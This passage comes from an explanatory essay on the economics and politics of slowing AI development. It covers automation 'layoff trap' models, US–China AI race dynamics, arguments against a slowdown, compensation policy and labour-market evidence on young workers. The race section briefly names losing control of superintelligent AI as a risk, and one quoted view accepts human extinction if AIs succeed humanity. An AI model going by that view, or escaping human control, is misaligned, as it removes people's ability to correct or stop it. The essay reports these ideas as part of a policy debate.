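Falk and Tsoukalas partly answer this by extending their model so that owners spend half their profits in the sector. Two firms then automate about 47% of tasks, and seven automate about 61%. With very many firms, the share is still 70%, because each firm receives almost none of the spending that its own decision affects. But the extension leaves out the money that firms pay to AI suppliers, which is also income that people, such as the electricians who wire data centres, can spend in the sector.

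The accounting has a more basic weakness because the model measures money rather than goods. In the basic version, people and AI produce the same amount per task, so total output stays the same however much firms automate. When displaced workers spend less, the same goods sell at lower prices. The remaining customers save what the firms lose in revenue, but the model counts only the firms' loss. Falk and Tsoukalas concede that they understate consumers' gains when AI raises output, but the basic version has the same problem. With the numbers in the worked example, a planner who used their measure and valued a dollar of wages the same as a dollar of profit would allow no automation, even if AI were free. The measure therefore leaves out most of what makes labour-saving machines useful.

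The loss is more real if prices are slow to fall, because goods then go unsold and firms cut production. Unpopular Front, a left-wing newsletter, links this to John Maynard Keynes's worry that wage cuts that look like a gain to one business would reduce sales for every business if they all made them. Central banks try to prevent such slumps, and MacDonell pointed out that the US Federal Reserve still had room to cut interest rates. None of the model's extensions includes a central bank. If a central bank restored the lost spending as firms automated, ℓ would fall towards zero and the gap would close.

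That depends on the central bank acting in time and on interest rates being high enough to cut. The Reuters commentary *Policy bazooka could fend off jobless AI world* accepts that consumers save money on cheaper goods and spend it elsewhere, which helps create new jobs, but warns that fiscal and monetary policy will be too slow to deal with short-term disruption. If so, the trap would be temporary, and its size would depend on how fast firms automated.

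The model cannot show this because it has no time dimension. It treats η, the share of a lost wage that workers recover, as fixed, although people probably recover more five years after a layoff than five months after it. If slower automation raised η, it would narrow the gap, which would connect the model to the argument that institutions need more time. But that connection has to come from other work, such as Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi's model, in which displaced workers take time to change jobs.

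Falk and Tsoukalas consider their single-sector model conservative, because in a real economy layoffs in one industry also reduce spending in others. But displaced workers find jobs in those other industries, and consumers spend there what they save on cheaper goods. A single-sector model can't show which effect is larger.

The two economists don't claim that their result describes the present economy. Boston University calls it "a structural vulnerability rather than an active crisis", because detecting the effect would take far more displacement than has happened so far. The clearest sign would be falling profits in industries with many layoffs, because a technology that reduces costs normally raises profits. Layoffs alone are weak evidence. Brunner (2026), in *The Economics of AI Anxiety*, argues that companies hired too many people during the pandemic and are now correcting this, citing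 AI as "air cover". His examples include the payments company Block, which cut 40% of its workforce.

The newsletter Unpopular Front criticises the paper for not going far enough. It argues that if competition forces firms to damage the economy they depend on, a tax seems too mild and society should coordinate investment instead. The paper's model gives little support for this, because a single tax at the right rate fully corrects the one failure it describes. The newsletter's stronger point comes from the economist James Crotty, who argued that firms often invest heavily in a technology they doubt because they fear what will happen if their competitors invest first. In that case, the waste includes the AI spending itself and could occur even if no one is laid off.

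### Competition when firms misjudge AI

Falk and Tsoukalas assume that firms know exactly what AI can do. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) describes managers who don't know this and feel pressure to automate before competitors gain an advantage. They see plausible AI output and conclude that AI has replaced the skill behind the work. They stop hiring, so fewer juniors learn the job, and when something breaks later, few people understand the system.

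Rohde combines existing studies and has no new data, and some of the evidence is dated. In one 2025 trial, experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI tools, but the tools have improved greatly since. The concern about training applies even if the tools work well. A firm that trains juniors may lose them to a competitor, so each firm would like the others to do the training, and AI makes it easier to do none. Like the layoff trap, this could leave a whole industry worse off than its firms intended.

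Harm can also begin before any firm adopts a machine. Gans (2026), in *Replaceable but Employed*, models workers who find their work less meaningful once a machine could do it. A developer may profit by demonstrating a machine publicly before licensing it, because the demonstration makes human work less valuable and so creates demand for the machine. A tax on automated tasks would come too late to prevent that loss. The idea is speculative, but it is one of the few economic arguments for restraining developers rather than their customers.

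### Rivalry between states

Governments may also adopt AI before they can manage it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that a race between the United States and China would bring the dangers of losing the race, starting a war and losing control of AI. The paper is mainly about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, but part of its argument concerns how armed forces would use weaker systems along the way.

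The argument starts from the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make other states feel less safe, so they take steps of their own. An AI race would speed up the automation of warfare and leave less time for decisions in a crisis. A general whose opponent can respond in seconds has a reason to let software respond too, even if nobody has tested it in a real war.

The most dangerous case is nuclear launch. Several countries have given assurances about keeping humans involved, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would respect that limit. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating launch decisions, and a weaker state losing ground might find automation attractive. Rendall and colleagues grant that AI could sometimes make more rational decisions than people. But it may miss things people grasp intuitively, adversaries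 can manipulate it, and officials under pressure may rely on it too much.

States also find it hard to tell who is ahead in AI. They can count planes and missiles, but tests of AI capabilities are imprecise and often misleading. Two governments might each believe that they would win a war, or one might fear that the other was about to gain a decisive lead. Some analysts worry that AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers. The political scientist James Fearon thinks that countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence's attempts to find them. But Rendall and colleagues point out that even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make a state quick to act in a crisis.

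Competition weakens regulation in the same way. A government can stop its own companies from cutting corners on safety, but no regulator has authority over governments. Critics of AI regulation in the United States, including the Trump administration, already cite the risk of falling behind competitors. Rohde thinks the same pressure affects ordinary adoption of AI. Once politicians treat AI as a matter of national advantage, they find restraint harder to defend, even where AI works poorly or does serious social harm.

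A state racing to develop AI resembles a firm that automates. The state expects to keep the benefits of being ahead while other countries bear much of the risk, and its rivals can't easily verify a promise to hold back. But in the model, a firm automates no matter what its rivals do, so reassuring it doesn't change its decision. Rendall and colleagues believe that China and the United States both have a vital interest in avoiding a race, in which case reassurance could persuade them to hold back.

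Suppose a government values mutual restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, both countries racing at 1, and being the only one to hold back at 0. It expects to do better by racing only if it thinks the other country is more likely than not to race. A mistaken belief that the other is racing could start a race neither government wanted. But if it values racing alone at 5, perhaps because it expects the winner to dominate the world, it will race whatever it believes about the other country, which puts it in the same position as the firms. The risk of a race therefore depends largely on whether governments think a lead in AI would be decisive.

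Rendall and colleagues think it is far from clear that the United States and China are racing. In public, at least, China doesn't talk or behave as though it were trying to reach superintelligence first. The United States has allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which is odd if it believes it is in such a race. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people and organisations linked to the United States have constructed almost the entire story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. However, public behaviour can't rule out a secret programme, and China might start racing because it believed what Americans were saying.

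States, unlike competing firms, also have an incentive to share what they learn about AI safety, because all of them would suffer if one lost control of a superintelligent system. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

This reason is much weaker for social disruption. If China automated its offices too quickly, most of the people who lost their jobs would be Chinese, and the American government might even see an advantage in it. A country also doesn't need its rival's agreement to protect its own workers. But it risks losing business if it acts alone, and Falk and Tsoukalas warn that an automation tax in one country could push automation offshore. They suggest international coordination or border charges like those some governments use for carbon. A border charge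 would be much harder to collect on a foreign chatbot that answers a company's telephone calls than on imported steel.

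## The case against slowing down

Opponents of a slowdown disagree about how much AI will change society. Some expect it to spread so gradually that institutions will have time to adapt without a slowdown. Others expect rapid change and welcome it, because they think delay would lead to more deaths and lost income than disruption would, or that a richer society could compensate the people who lose out. Still others think people can learn to handle AI only by using it. Many in all these groups also argue that China would keep developing AI regardless, which bears on whether a slowdown is feasible rather than whether it is desirable.

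### Slow adoption

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, is the best-known case that AI will spread slowly. They use "normal" to include technologies as important as electricity and the internet, because people kept control of them and their largest effects took decades to arrive.

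They separate four stages. Invention produces new AI methods, such as language models, and innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the broader social process by which its use spreads, as workplaces, laws and habits change to support it.

Different obstacles slow each stage. Invention is slowed by the expense of computing and by researchers' tendency to crowd around popular ideas, which led the field to neglect neural networks for decades. Innovation is slow wherever errors can do serious harm and developers can't simulate the real world. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, since better software lets them collect better driving data, but the process took more than two decades because developers had to keep each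 round safe. Much of a company's knowledge is also unwritten, so developers may have to repeat the learning in every industry, or even in every firm.

A new technology can spread only as fast as organisations change. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity barely affected the productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from electric power until they redesigned whole buildings around production lines, gave workers more autonomy and changed how they hired and trained people.

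Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that sudden leaps in AI methods are possible but that sudden economic effects are implausible. They think this holds however fast the methods improve, because AI's benefits and risks both come mainly from deployment. If they are right, slowing frontier development would do little about displacement, since its pace depends on how fast customers adopt AI.

### Resilience instead of restriction

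Narayanan and Kapoor share many of the worries behind the argument from disruption. They list massive job losses in particular occupations, growing inequality, concentrated power and democratic backsliding among AI's dangers, and they think that if AI is a normal technology, these matter far more than catastrophe. But they reject restricting AI as a way to deal with these dangers.

They prefer resilience, which is a society's capacity to absorb a shock and keep functioning. Some of their proposals would help however AI turns out, such as protecting the free press, hiring technical experts into government, setting up early-warning systems and encouraging software companies to use AI to find their own security flaws. Other proposals depend on AI staying normal. They want governments to promote competition between developers, including through open models that anyone can download, but admit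 this could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

They oppose nonproliferation policies, which limit who can obtain powerful AI, for example by requiring a licence to build it. Such policies would leave fewer companies in the market and more products dependent on the same few models. One flaw could then expose all those products, much as worms once spread widely because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows.

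*Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (2026), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that restrictions tend to grow. Models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones, so a government trying to keep dangerous capabilities scarce would have to control more and more of what researchers publish. The paper cites encryption as a precedent. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations rolled back the restrictions, and online banking now depends on encryption.

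This argument works better against licences than against pacing. A limit on how fast capabilities advance could apply to every developer without reducing their number, although enforcing it might still require some of the powers that Kapoor and Narayanan fear.

Resilience also depends on the same institutions whose slowness is the problem. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the American state has been "hobbled by decades of accumulating veto points and creeping proceduralism", and that it has done little so far to build resilience against AI. They still want to repair ordinary policymaking, because AI won't be the last technology to need it. But people who want a slower pace can agree and reply that repairing a government takes years.

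Slow adoption also doesn't protect anyone from people who misuse AI. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker can do harm without first reorganising a company, and so can someone who floods a social network with propaganda. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) discusses whether AI is normal. Kapoor and Narayanan say he agrees with them that AI's effects on jobs have been slow, but thinks its unpredictable dangers justify extraordinary restrictions on what companies may sell.

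### What they have said about recent progress

Rapid AI progress doesn't by itself refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who never predicted that progress would stall. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they found it strange that they had gained so many new readers because of disappointment with one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.

Kapoor and Narayanan have since accepted much of the evidence for faster frontier development. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor, Narayanan and several colleagues objected that the prompt was many thousands of lines long and that Google had not released the code. They still counted the project as part of the "mounting evidence" that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no help.

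Narayanan (2026) added a condition to the framework in July, writing in *What will be left for us to work on?* that it is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one that recursive self-improvement might cause. He takes that possibility seriously, but he doesn't think any achievement inside a laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work.

In the newest statement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and the speed of human and organisational change to remain the main constraint. They see a growing gap between AI's rapid progress on tasks whose results are easy to check and its progress on open-ended tasks. They had agents write AI research papers, which expert reviewers rejected, and plan to repeat the test with newer models.

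Although their argument is usually cited against slowing down, they also write that slowing the pace of change "can buy valuable time to shape technology's impacts". They object to preserving the status quo as a goal in itself, and give the example of resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

Software doesn't fit the thesis well. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI's effect on real software engineering was hard to measure but seemed modest. By January 2026, as Amodei noted, AI was writing nearly all of the code for some engineers, and in July Narayanan said that programmers and AI researchers had been the first to face the question of how to adapt. Programmers can easily test AI's work and don't need anyone's permission to change their tools, so the limits on how fast AI spreads were weak there. Those limits are probably weaker in accounting or translation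 than in surgery.

The limits might also fail more generally. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay on the dispute, contrasts Narayanan and Kapoor's picture, in which AI improves through contact with real users, with a scenario in which a laboratory develops superintelligence in relative isolation. The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, suggests a more ordinary way to teach models unwritten knowledge. A company could pay enough people to let it record them at work, then add the recordings to its next training run. The recordings might well teach a model how a claims adjuster handles a difficult customer, but they would not settle who is liable when the model gets a claim wrong or persuade a regulator to let the model handle claims.

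### Adoption so far

The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in the last two weeks. The share saying yes rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. At that rate, the share would reach half of American firms in about three more years.

The figure for the end of October was 25.0%, but the question had changed by then. Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that, under an executive order, the bureau now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI". An earlier change, in November 2025, widened the question from AI used in producing goods or services to AI used in any business function, so this year's figures are not directly comparable with older ones.

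Other measures of AI use are higher. More than half of businesses were paying for an AI product by September 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), which uses spending records from Ramp, a corporate card provider. Ramp's customers may not be typical, but its figures also leave out free tools and the AI inside other software. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of firms actively used AI.

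How much firms use AI matters more than whether they use it, and the evidence on this supports Narayanan and Kapoor. The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, or about 4% of a 40-hour week. Nine in ten said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years. Similarly, in the Census Bureau's survey last winter, 95.7% of firms said that AI had not changed their total employment in the previous six months (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*).

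But these surveys of AI's effects date from early 2026, before much of the year's progress. Counting firms also understates how many people work with AI, because large firms are more likely to use it. Willison calculates that about 41% of companies with at least 250 employees were using it by early October, compared with 23% of those with fewer than five.

The comparison with electricity may also fail once firms have adopted AI. Electric motors installed in a factory in 1900 did not become more powerful afterwards, but a company that has reorganised its customer service around a chatbot can get a much better model from the same supplier overnight, without repeating most of the work. Slow adoption today is therefore weak evidence that later models will also take effect slowly, though it does suggest that there is some time left to prepare for them.

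### What a year's delay would cost

People who expect AI to transform the economy have a different reason to oppose delay, which is that it postpones the benefits. The size of the loss depends on how much AI would speed up economic growth and for how long.

Suppose an economy produces $30 trillion a year, roughly as much as the American one, and would grow by 2% a year without AI. With AI it grows at a higher rate, g, for ten years and then returns to 2%. If AI arrives a year late, the ten fast years start and end a year later. Output is lower throughout the first ten years, and the economy catches up in the eleventh. As a share of one year's output at the start, the total loss is

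loss = (g − 0.02) × ((1 + g)¹⁰ − 1) / g

| Growth with AI | Output lost in each of the ten years | Total loss as a share of one year's output | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.0% | 11.5% | $3.4 trillion |
| 4% | 1.9% | 24% | $7.2 trillion |
| 14% | 10.5% | 232% | $70 trillion |

The 3% case costs each American about $10,000 over the decade. The 14% case is close to Anthropic's extreme scenario, in which GDP grows more than seven times as fast as it does now, according to NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact*. If AI raised growth permanently, the economy would never catch up, and at 3% growth, output would be 1% lower in every later year than it could have been.

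A delay could still be worthwhile if it prevented a large enough harm. A slump that kept output 4% below normal for three years would cost this economy about $3.6 trillion, slightly more than the delay costs in the 3% case. But if the delay reduced the chance of such a slump only from 20% to 10%, its expected benefit would be about $0.36 trillion, roughly a tenth of its cost. Supporters of a slowdown can reply that adding up output treats all losses alike, even though losing a job usually hurts a family more than a smaller rise in share prices hurts an investor.

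The calculation also assumes that delaying frontier development by a year delays all of the extra growth by a year. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, much of the next decade's growth from AI will come from firms learning to use models that already exist. If only a quarter of the extra growth depended on newer models, the cost in the 3% case would fall to about $0.9 trillion. Opponents of a slowdown therefore can't fully rely on both the lost growth and the slow spread of AI. The more slowly AI spreads, the less a pause in frontier development would cost and the less disruption it would prevent.

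Delayed medicine is the more serious harm. About 60 million people die each year. If AI eventually led to treatments that prevented one in twenty of those deaths, a year's delay would mean three million more deaths, and Amodei expects AI to achieve far more than that. No plausible improvement in unemployment insurance would make up for those deaths.

One response is that clinical trials limit medical progress more than drug discovery does. A better model doesn't make patients respond to a treatment any sooner. If promising drugs are already waiting for trials, slowing frontier development by a year would delay the average cure by less than a year. Kapoor and colleagues agree about the bottleneck and ask how governments could make testing faster, for example with the kind of simulations that Amodei also favours. On that view, someone who wants cures sooner may achieve more by reforming drug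 trials than by opposing an AI slowdown. Nobody knows how far this holds, because better models might also design better trials.

### The comparison with past technologies

Matthew Barnett co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work. He thinks delay would mean giving up more than its supporters realise. Many of them say they favour technology and economic growth and make an exception only for AI. Barnett argues that this position will become harder to hold as AI accounts for more of the economy's growth. Simple growth models predict that AI able to replace human labour would raise growth rates tenfold or more. Most new technology would then come from AI, so stopping AI would be almost the same as stopping technology. He compares a pause today to a pause on electricity in 1880.

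Barnett also accepts that AI may destroy familiar ways of life, but argues that earlier technologies did the same and were worth it. Hunter-gatherers would have seen the arrival of farming as the end of everything that mattered, and war, slavery and the spread of farming populations did wipe out whole cultures. Barnett is still glad that farming arrived, and he would accept losing the world he grew up in for similar progress. He applies the same reasoning even to the possible extinction of humanity, because he thinks AIs would also be beings whose lives matter. The comparison with farming can support his view of social disruption even if one rejects his view of extinction.

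Critics answered that the first farmers expected to eat the bread themselves and didn't know what would follow. Most hunter-gatherers never chose farming, because farmers outnumbered them and pushed them out. Barnett replied that most people today aren't developing AI either, so humanity as a whole isn't making this choice. That reply weakens his case, because he can accept the trade for himself, but a few companies are making it for everyone else. This is one reason supporters of pacing want time for public deliberation.

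Past technologies also show that progress was worth having, but not that people were better off for getting it quickly. Farming took thousands of years to spread. A one-year pause on electricity in 1880 would have made little difference for a long time, because factories took decades to benefit from it. Barnett's argument is strong against a permanent ban on AI, and against a long pause if AI would raise growth tenfold. It is much weaker against a policy that spread the same change over a few more years.

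### Compensation instead of delay

A government could also let AI advance and compensate the people who lose from it. If AI makes a country richer, the winners gain more than the losers lose, so the government can tax some of the gains to insure and retrain workers. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects AI to keep improving very fast but to enter the economy more slowly. He told NPR that if growth were as high as in the extreme scenario, policymakers would have options "unimaginable today", and that they should "get ready to spend".

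Anthropic has published a plan for handling economic disruption from AI, the Economic Policy Framework that accompanies Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. At around 5% unemployment, the company recommends training grants, looser occupational licensing and wage insurance, which covers part of the lost pay when someone has to take a lower-paid job. At 10%, it would prioritize larger unemployment benefits and help for particular industries. If unemployment reached unprecedented levels, governments might need to provide a basic income or give everyone a share in companies, but Anthropic is less certain about what would work.

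There is a strong case in principle for compensation, which keeps the benefits of AI and helps the people who need it, but governments often don't pay it. *The China Syndrome* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2013) found that in American regions hit by the China shock, government transfers rose by only about a tenth of the wages that households lost. The country as a whole could have afforded much more.

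Governments can act quickly in an obvious emergency. In March 2020 Congress expanded unemployment benefits within weeks of the first pandemic closures. But state computer systems were too old to pay each worker a set share of lost wages, so Congress added a flat $600 a week to benefits. Many people received more than they had earned in their jobs, while others waited weeks for their first payment. Anthropic says that benefit systems need modernising before they can expand quickly, and that advances in AI may make some of its proposals outdated before governments can carry them out.

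Compensation for losses from AI is also hard to target. Unemployment insurance generally covers people who have lost a job, so it doesn't help a graduate who can't find a first one. A call-centre worker in Manila who loses work to an American chatbot has no claim on the American government, which taxes the profits.

The money to support people who lose work isn't guaranteed either. The US government raises most of its revenue from income and payroll taxes on wages. If AI reduced the share of national income that goes to workers, that revenue could grow slowly or shrink just as more people needed support. Anthropic accepts that governments would need new sources of tax revenue if unemployment became very high. The new taxes would mostly have to fall on profits and wealth, whose owners would have more money than ever to spend on opposing them.

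Slowing AI takes political will too, and a government that can't update its benefit system may not be able to supervise the training of AI models. Governments already send people money on a large scale. Compensation therefore seems the better first response to moderate displacement, provided governments build the system before they need it.

If displacement came too fast for any benefit system, both compensation and a slower pace would be necessary. Anthropic agrees, and wants policymakers to consider the pace of AI's rollout as well as compensation if AI becomes a general substitute for human labour. They could, for example, reward firms that manage displacement gradually. This would slow adoption but would not limit frontier development.

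### Learning by using AI

Some opponents of a slowdown believe that people learn to handle a technology only by using it. Teachers found out how pupils would cheat with chatbots, and how chatbots could help, after pupils already had them. Joshua Gans has built an economic model of this kind of learning. On this view, a delay postpones the lessons along with the harm, so people are no better prepared when the technology arrives.

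The argument that people learn by using AI works better against limits on adoption than against limits on frontier development. If developers released new models less often, people could keep using the existing ones, and what they learned would stay relevant for longer. This learning also depends on people being able to notice and correct mistakes, as when a school drops a chatbot that teaches badly. The closure of a local newspaper is harder to reverse.

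## Evidence on jobs, wages and financial stability

Economists have not found widespread job losses from AI. Employers are hiring fewer young Americans into occupations where AI can do much of the work, but economists disagree about how much of that decline AI caused. The unemployment argument for slowing AI therefore relies mainly on forecasts, which differ enormously. The race to build AI could also hurt the economy through financial markets, even if AI causes no job losses.

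### The official figures

American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected them to add 86,000, according to Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026). PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that the government also removed 78,000 jobs from its earlier counts for September and October. The unemployment rate still fell to 4.0%, but the labour force shrank by 178,000. A smaller labour force can lower the rate without anyone finding work, because people who stop looking no longer count as unemployed. Economists called the jobs report confusing, according to Global News' *U.S. saw surprise November job losses as economists still expect rate hike* (2026).

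These figures have plausible explanations other than AI. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) points to high interest rates and inflation. Net immigration is also close to zero, so the economy needs fewer new jobs each month to keep unemployment from rising. The economist Dean Baker told Xinhua that the recent average of 47,000 a month is enough by most estimates. Transport and warehousing firms cut 13,000 jobs in November and financial firms cut 5,000, the opposite of what one would expect if chatbots were causing the decline.

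National totals can't show much about the impact of AI, because they combine the occupations it affects with those it doesn't. Researchers have therefore looked for groups of workers to compare.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence of harm comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) updated a study they first published in August 2025. They followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, at the same set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how much of the work a language model could do or speed up, and compared people of the same age across the groups.

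Employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 11% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. In the other three groups it grew by about 10%. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups, compared with 15% lower a year earlier. There is no comparable gap among older workers, and total employment at these firms rose by about 6%.

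Most of these young people were never hired, rather than laid off because of AI. Since 2022, young workers in the most exposed occupations have become less likely to leave or lose their jobs, by at least as much as those in the least exposed ones. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of Californian unemployment claims in which Hyman and colleagues found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among graduates in exposed jobs.

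Two details make AI a more likely cause of the fall in youth employment. Employment has fallen in occupations where Anthropic's records show that people mostly hand tasks over to Claude, but not in those where people mostly use Claude to help them do the tasks. The decline is also steepest in the states where people use Claude most, at about 19% for young workers in the most exposed group, although those states may differ in other ways. Base pay has changed little in either kind of occupation, but the pay data exclude bonuses and shares, which matter most in the best-paid exposed jobs.

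The three economists say they have not shown that AI caused the gap. The hardest problem is education, because exposed occupations employ more graduates. When the economists compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed groups falls from 18 percentage points to 9 and is only weakly significant. If employers want fewer graduates because AI can now do what universities teach, adjusting for education hides part of AI's effect. But if recent graduates are struggling because they learned less as a result of the pandemic, the adjustment correctly removes the effect of a different cause.

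The ADP sample also overstates the change in the country as a whole. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap was 13.2 percentage points in the ADP data, but 2.2 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The two estimates are close for professional, information and financial services, where both exceed 20 points, and differ mostly for schools, hospitals and public administration. The 19% figure is therefore more credible for young people seeking office jobs in business than for young workers in general.

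### Danish workers who used chatbots

The payroll data show which jobs AI could affect but not which employers use it. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, had data on both. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces, all in 11 highly exposed occupations such as accounting, journalism and software development. They matched the answers to government records of pay and hours, and compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT came out.

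Earnings and hours changed by the same amount in both groups, and the estimates are precise enough to rule out an average effect larger than 2%. This held even for daily chatbot users. But at employers that promoted chatbots, about 17% of users had taken on new tasks, such as checking the AI's output. Chatbot users were also more likely to change occupation. Earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for those who switched than for other workers, but too few switched to affect the average.

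Young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI has fallen in Denmark too. But it fell no further at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that didn't, which counts against AI as the cause.

AI could still be responsible. An employer might stop hiring juniors because it expects AI to do their work in two years, even if it doesn't encourage anyone to use a chatbot today. And if displaced workers spend less, businesses with and without AI both lose sales, so comparing them can't reveal the damage. The Danish records also end in December 2024, before AI agents improved rapidly. They are good evidence that two years of chatbot use had little effect on pay and hours, but they provide little evidence about 2026.

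### Unemployment and customer service

Anthropic's economists used the US government's monthly household survey to compare unemployment among the quarter of workers whose tasks people most often give to Claude with unemployment among workers whose tasks hardly appear in Claude's records. The difference barely changed after ChatGPT's release. They could detect a change of about one percentage point, so they would have seen a white-collar recession but might have missed a smaller rise.

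Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar* that Peter McCrory, who leads Anthropic's economics team, repeated the comparison with newer data in July 2026 and again found no relative rise. McCrory did not expect AI to make unemployment noticeably higher within a year. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had predicted in May 2025 that unemployment could reach 10–20% within one to five years. The data are evidence against a rise that large early in that period, but cannot yet test the prediction for the later years.

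McCrory also acknowledged that employers were hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs. In their earlier analysis, Anthropic's economists estimated that people aged 22 to 25 had become 14% less likely to start such a job than in 2022, a barely statistically significant result. Hiring can fall without raising measured unemployment among exposed workers. A graduate who has never worked has no previous occupation, so the survey can't count her among unemployed workers from exposed jobs, and if she returns to university, she isn't counted as unemployed.

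Customer service is one of the jobs where displacement should appear first. Anthropic's economists rank it second in exposure, after computer programming, based on the tasks people already give Claude. Lichtenberg reports that the US government projects slower growth through 2034 for occupations such as customer support. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that young people's employment in customer support has already fallen substantially. But Humlum and Vestergaard found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings in any of the 11 Danish occupations they studied, including customer support.

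### Why the studies disagree

The size of the groups explains some of the disagreement. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups in 2022. A 21-point gap among those workers comes to at most 1.2% of all jobs in the sample, spread over three and a half years. An effect that small can easily go unnoticed in a national average, even if it is disastrous for people leaving university.

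Interest rates are the main rival explanation. The US Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, so a hiring slump caused by expensive borrowing would look much like one caused by AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for how strongly each occupation had responded to earlier rate changes, and the gap stayed at 18 percentage points. Jobs that depend heavily on interest rates, such as construction jobs, also tend to have little exposure to AI. But the adjustment relies on rate changes before 2020, which mostly affected industries that make goods, so it may miss how expensive borrowing affected office employers in 2022.

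Brunner argues that employers are correcting a hiring boom, but that would explain only part of the decline. During the pandemic, young people's employment held up much better in exposed office jobs than in jobs done in person. By mid-2020, their employment in exposed jobs, relative to the least exposed ones, was about 13 percentage points above its 2018–2019 level. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the boom by November 2022. If employers had only been correcting their earlier hiring, the decline should have stopped then, but it continued for another 17 points. Excluding technology firms, where the boom was most notorious, makes little difference.

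Researchers also mean different things by exposure. Some rate what AI could do, while Anthropic counts what people actually ask Claude to do, which is far less. The choice of rating matters little in the payroll data, where youth employment in the most exposed group still falls by 10% to 13% under five alternative measures. The results change much more when researchers ask whether each employer uses AI, as the Danish study shows, because an exposed occupation can shrink even at a firm that doesn't use AI.

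Similar methods can give different results when applied to different data. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements, and found that remote work accounts for much of the apparent effect of AI on junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed that method as closely as they could with payroll records, and found that exposure to AI still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. Neither study can establish the cause. AI probably caused part of the fall in junior office hiring, but no study yet shows how much.

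### How a model turns AI into unemployment

These effects are small, so the larger ones that many people fear can only be forecast for now. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) model the American economy up to 2030 for the Anthropic Institute, which is part of the AI company Anthropic. In their model, AI can directly affect tasks only in cognitive occupations, which include management, professional, sales and office jobs and employ 62% of workers. Other occupations, such as building and electrical work, are not directly affected.

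The model begins with the share of all human work that AI could affect and how often people would use AI for that work. Some of that use helps a worker, and the rest replaces one. New tasks for people then make up for part of the loss. To a first approximation,

human work lost = share AI could affect × share of that done with AI × share that replaces workers × (1 − new tasks per automated task)

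The economists chose three sets of values for 2030.

| Assumption for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work AI could affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of AI use that replaces a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Human work lost | 1% | 7% | 27% |

Losing 27% of human work to AI does not by itself put 27% of people out of work, because AI also makes the economy richer, which raises demand for the work it can't do. If people could change occupations and wages could adjust instantly, displaced office workers would fill the new jobs and unemployment would not rise.

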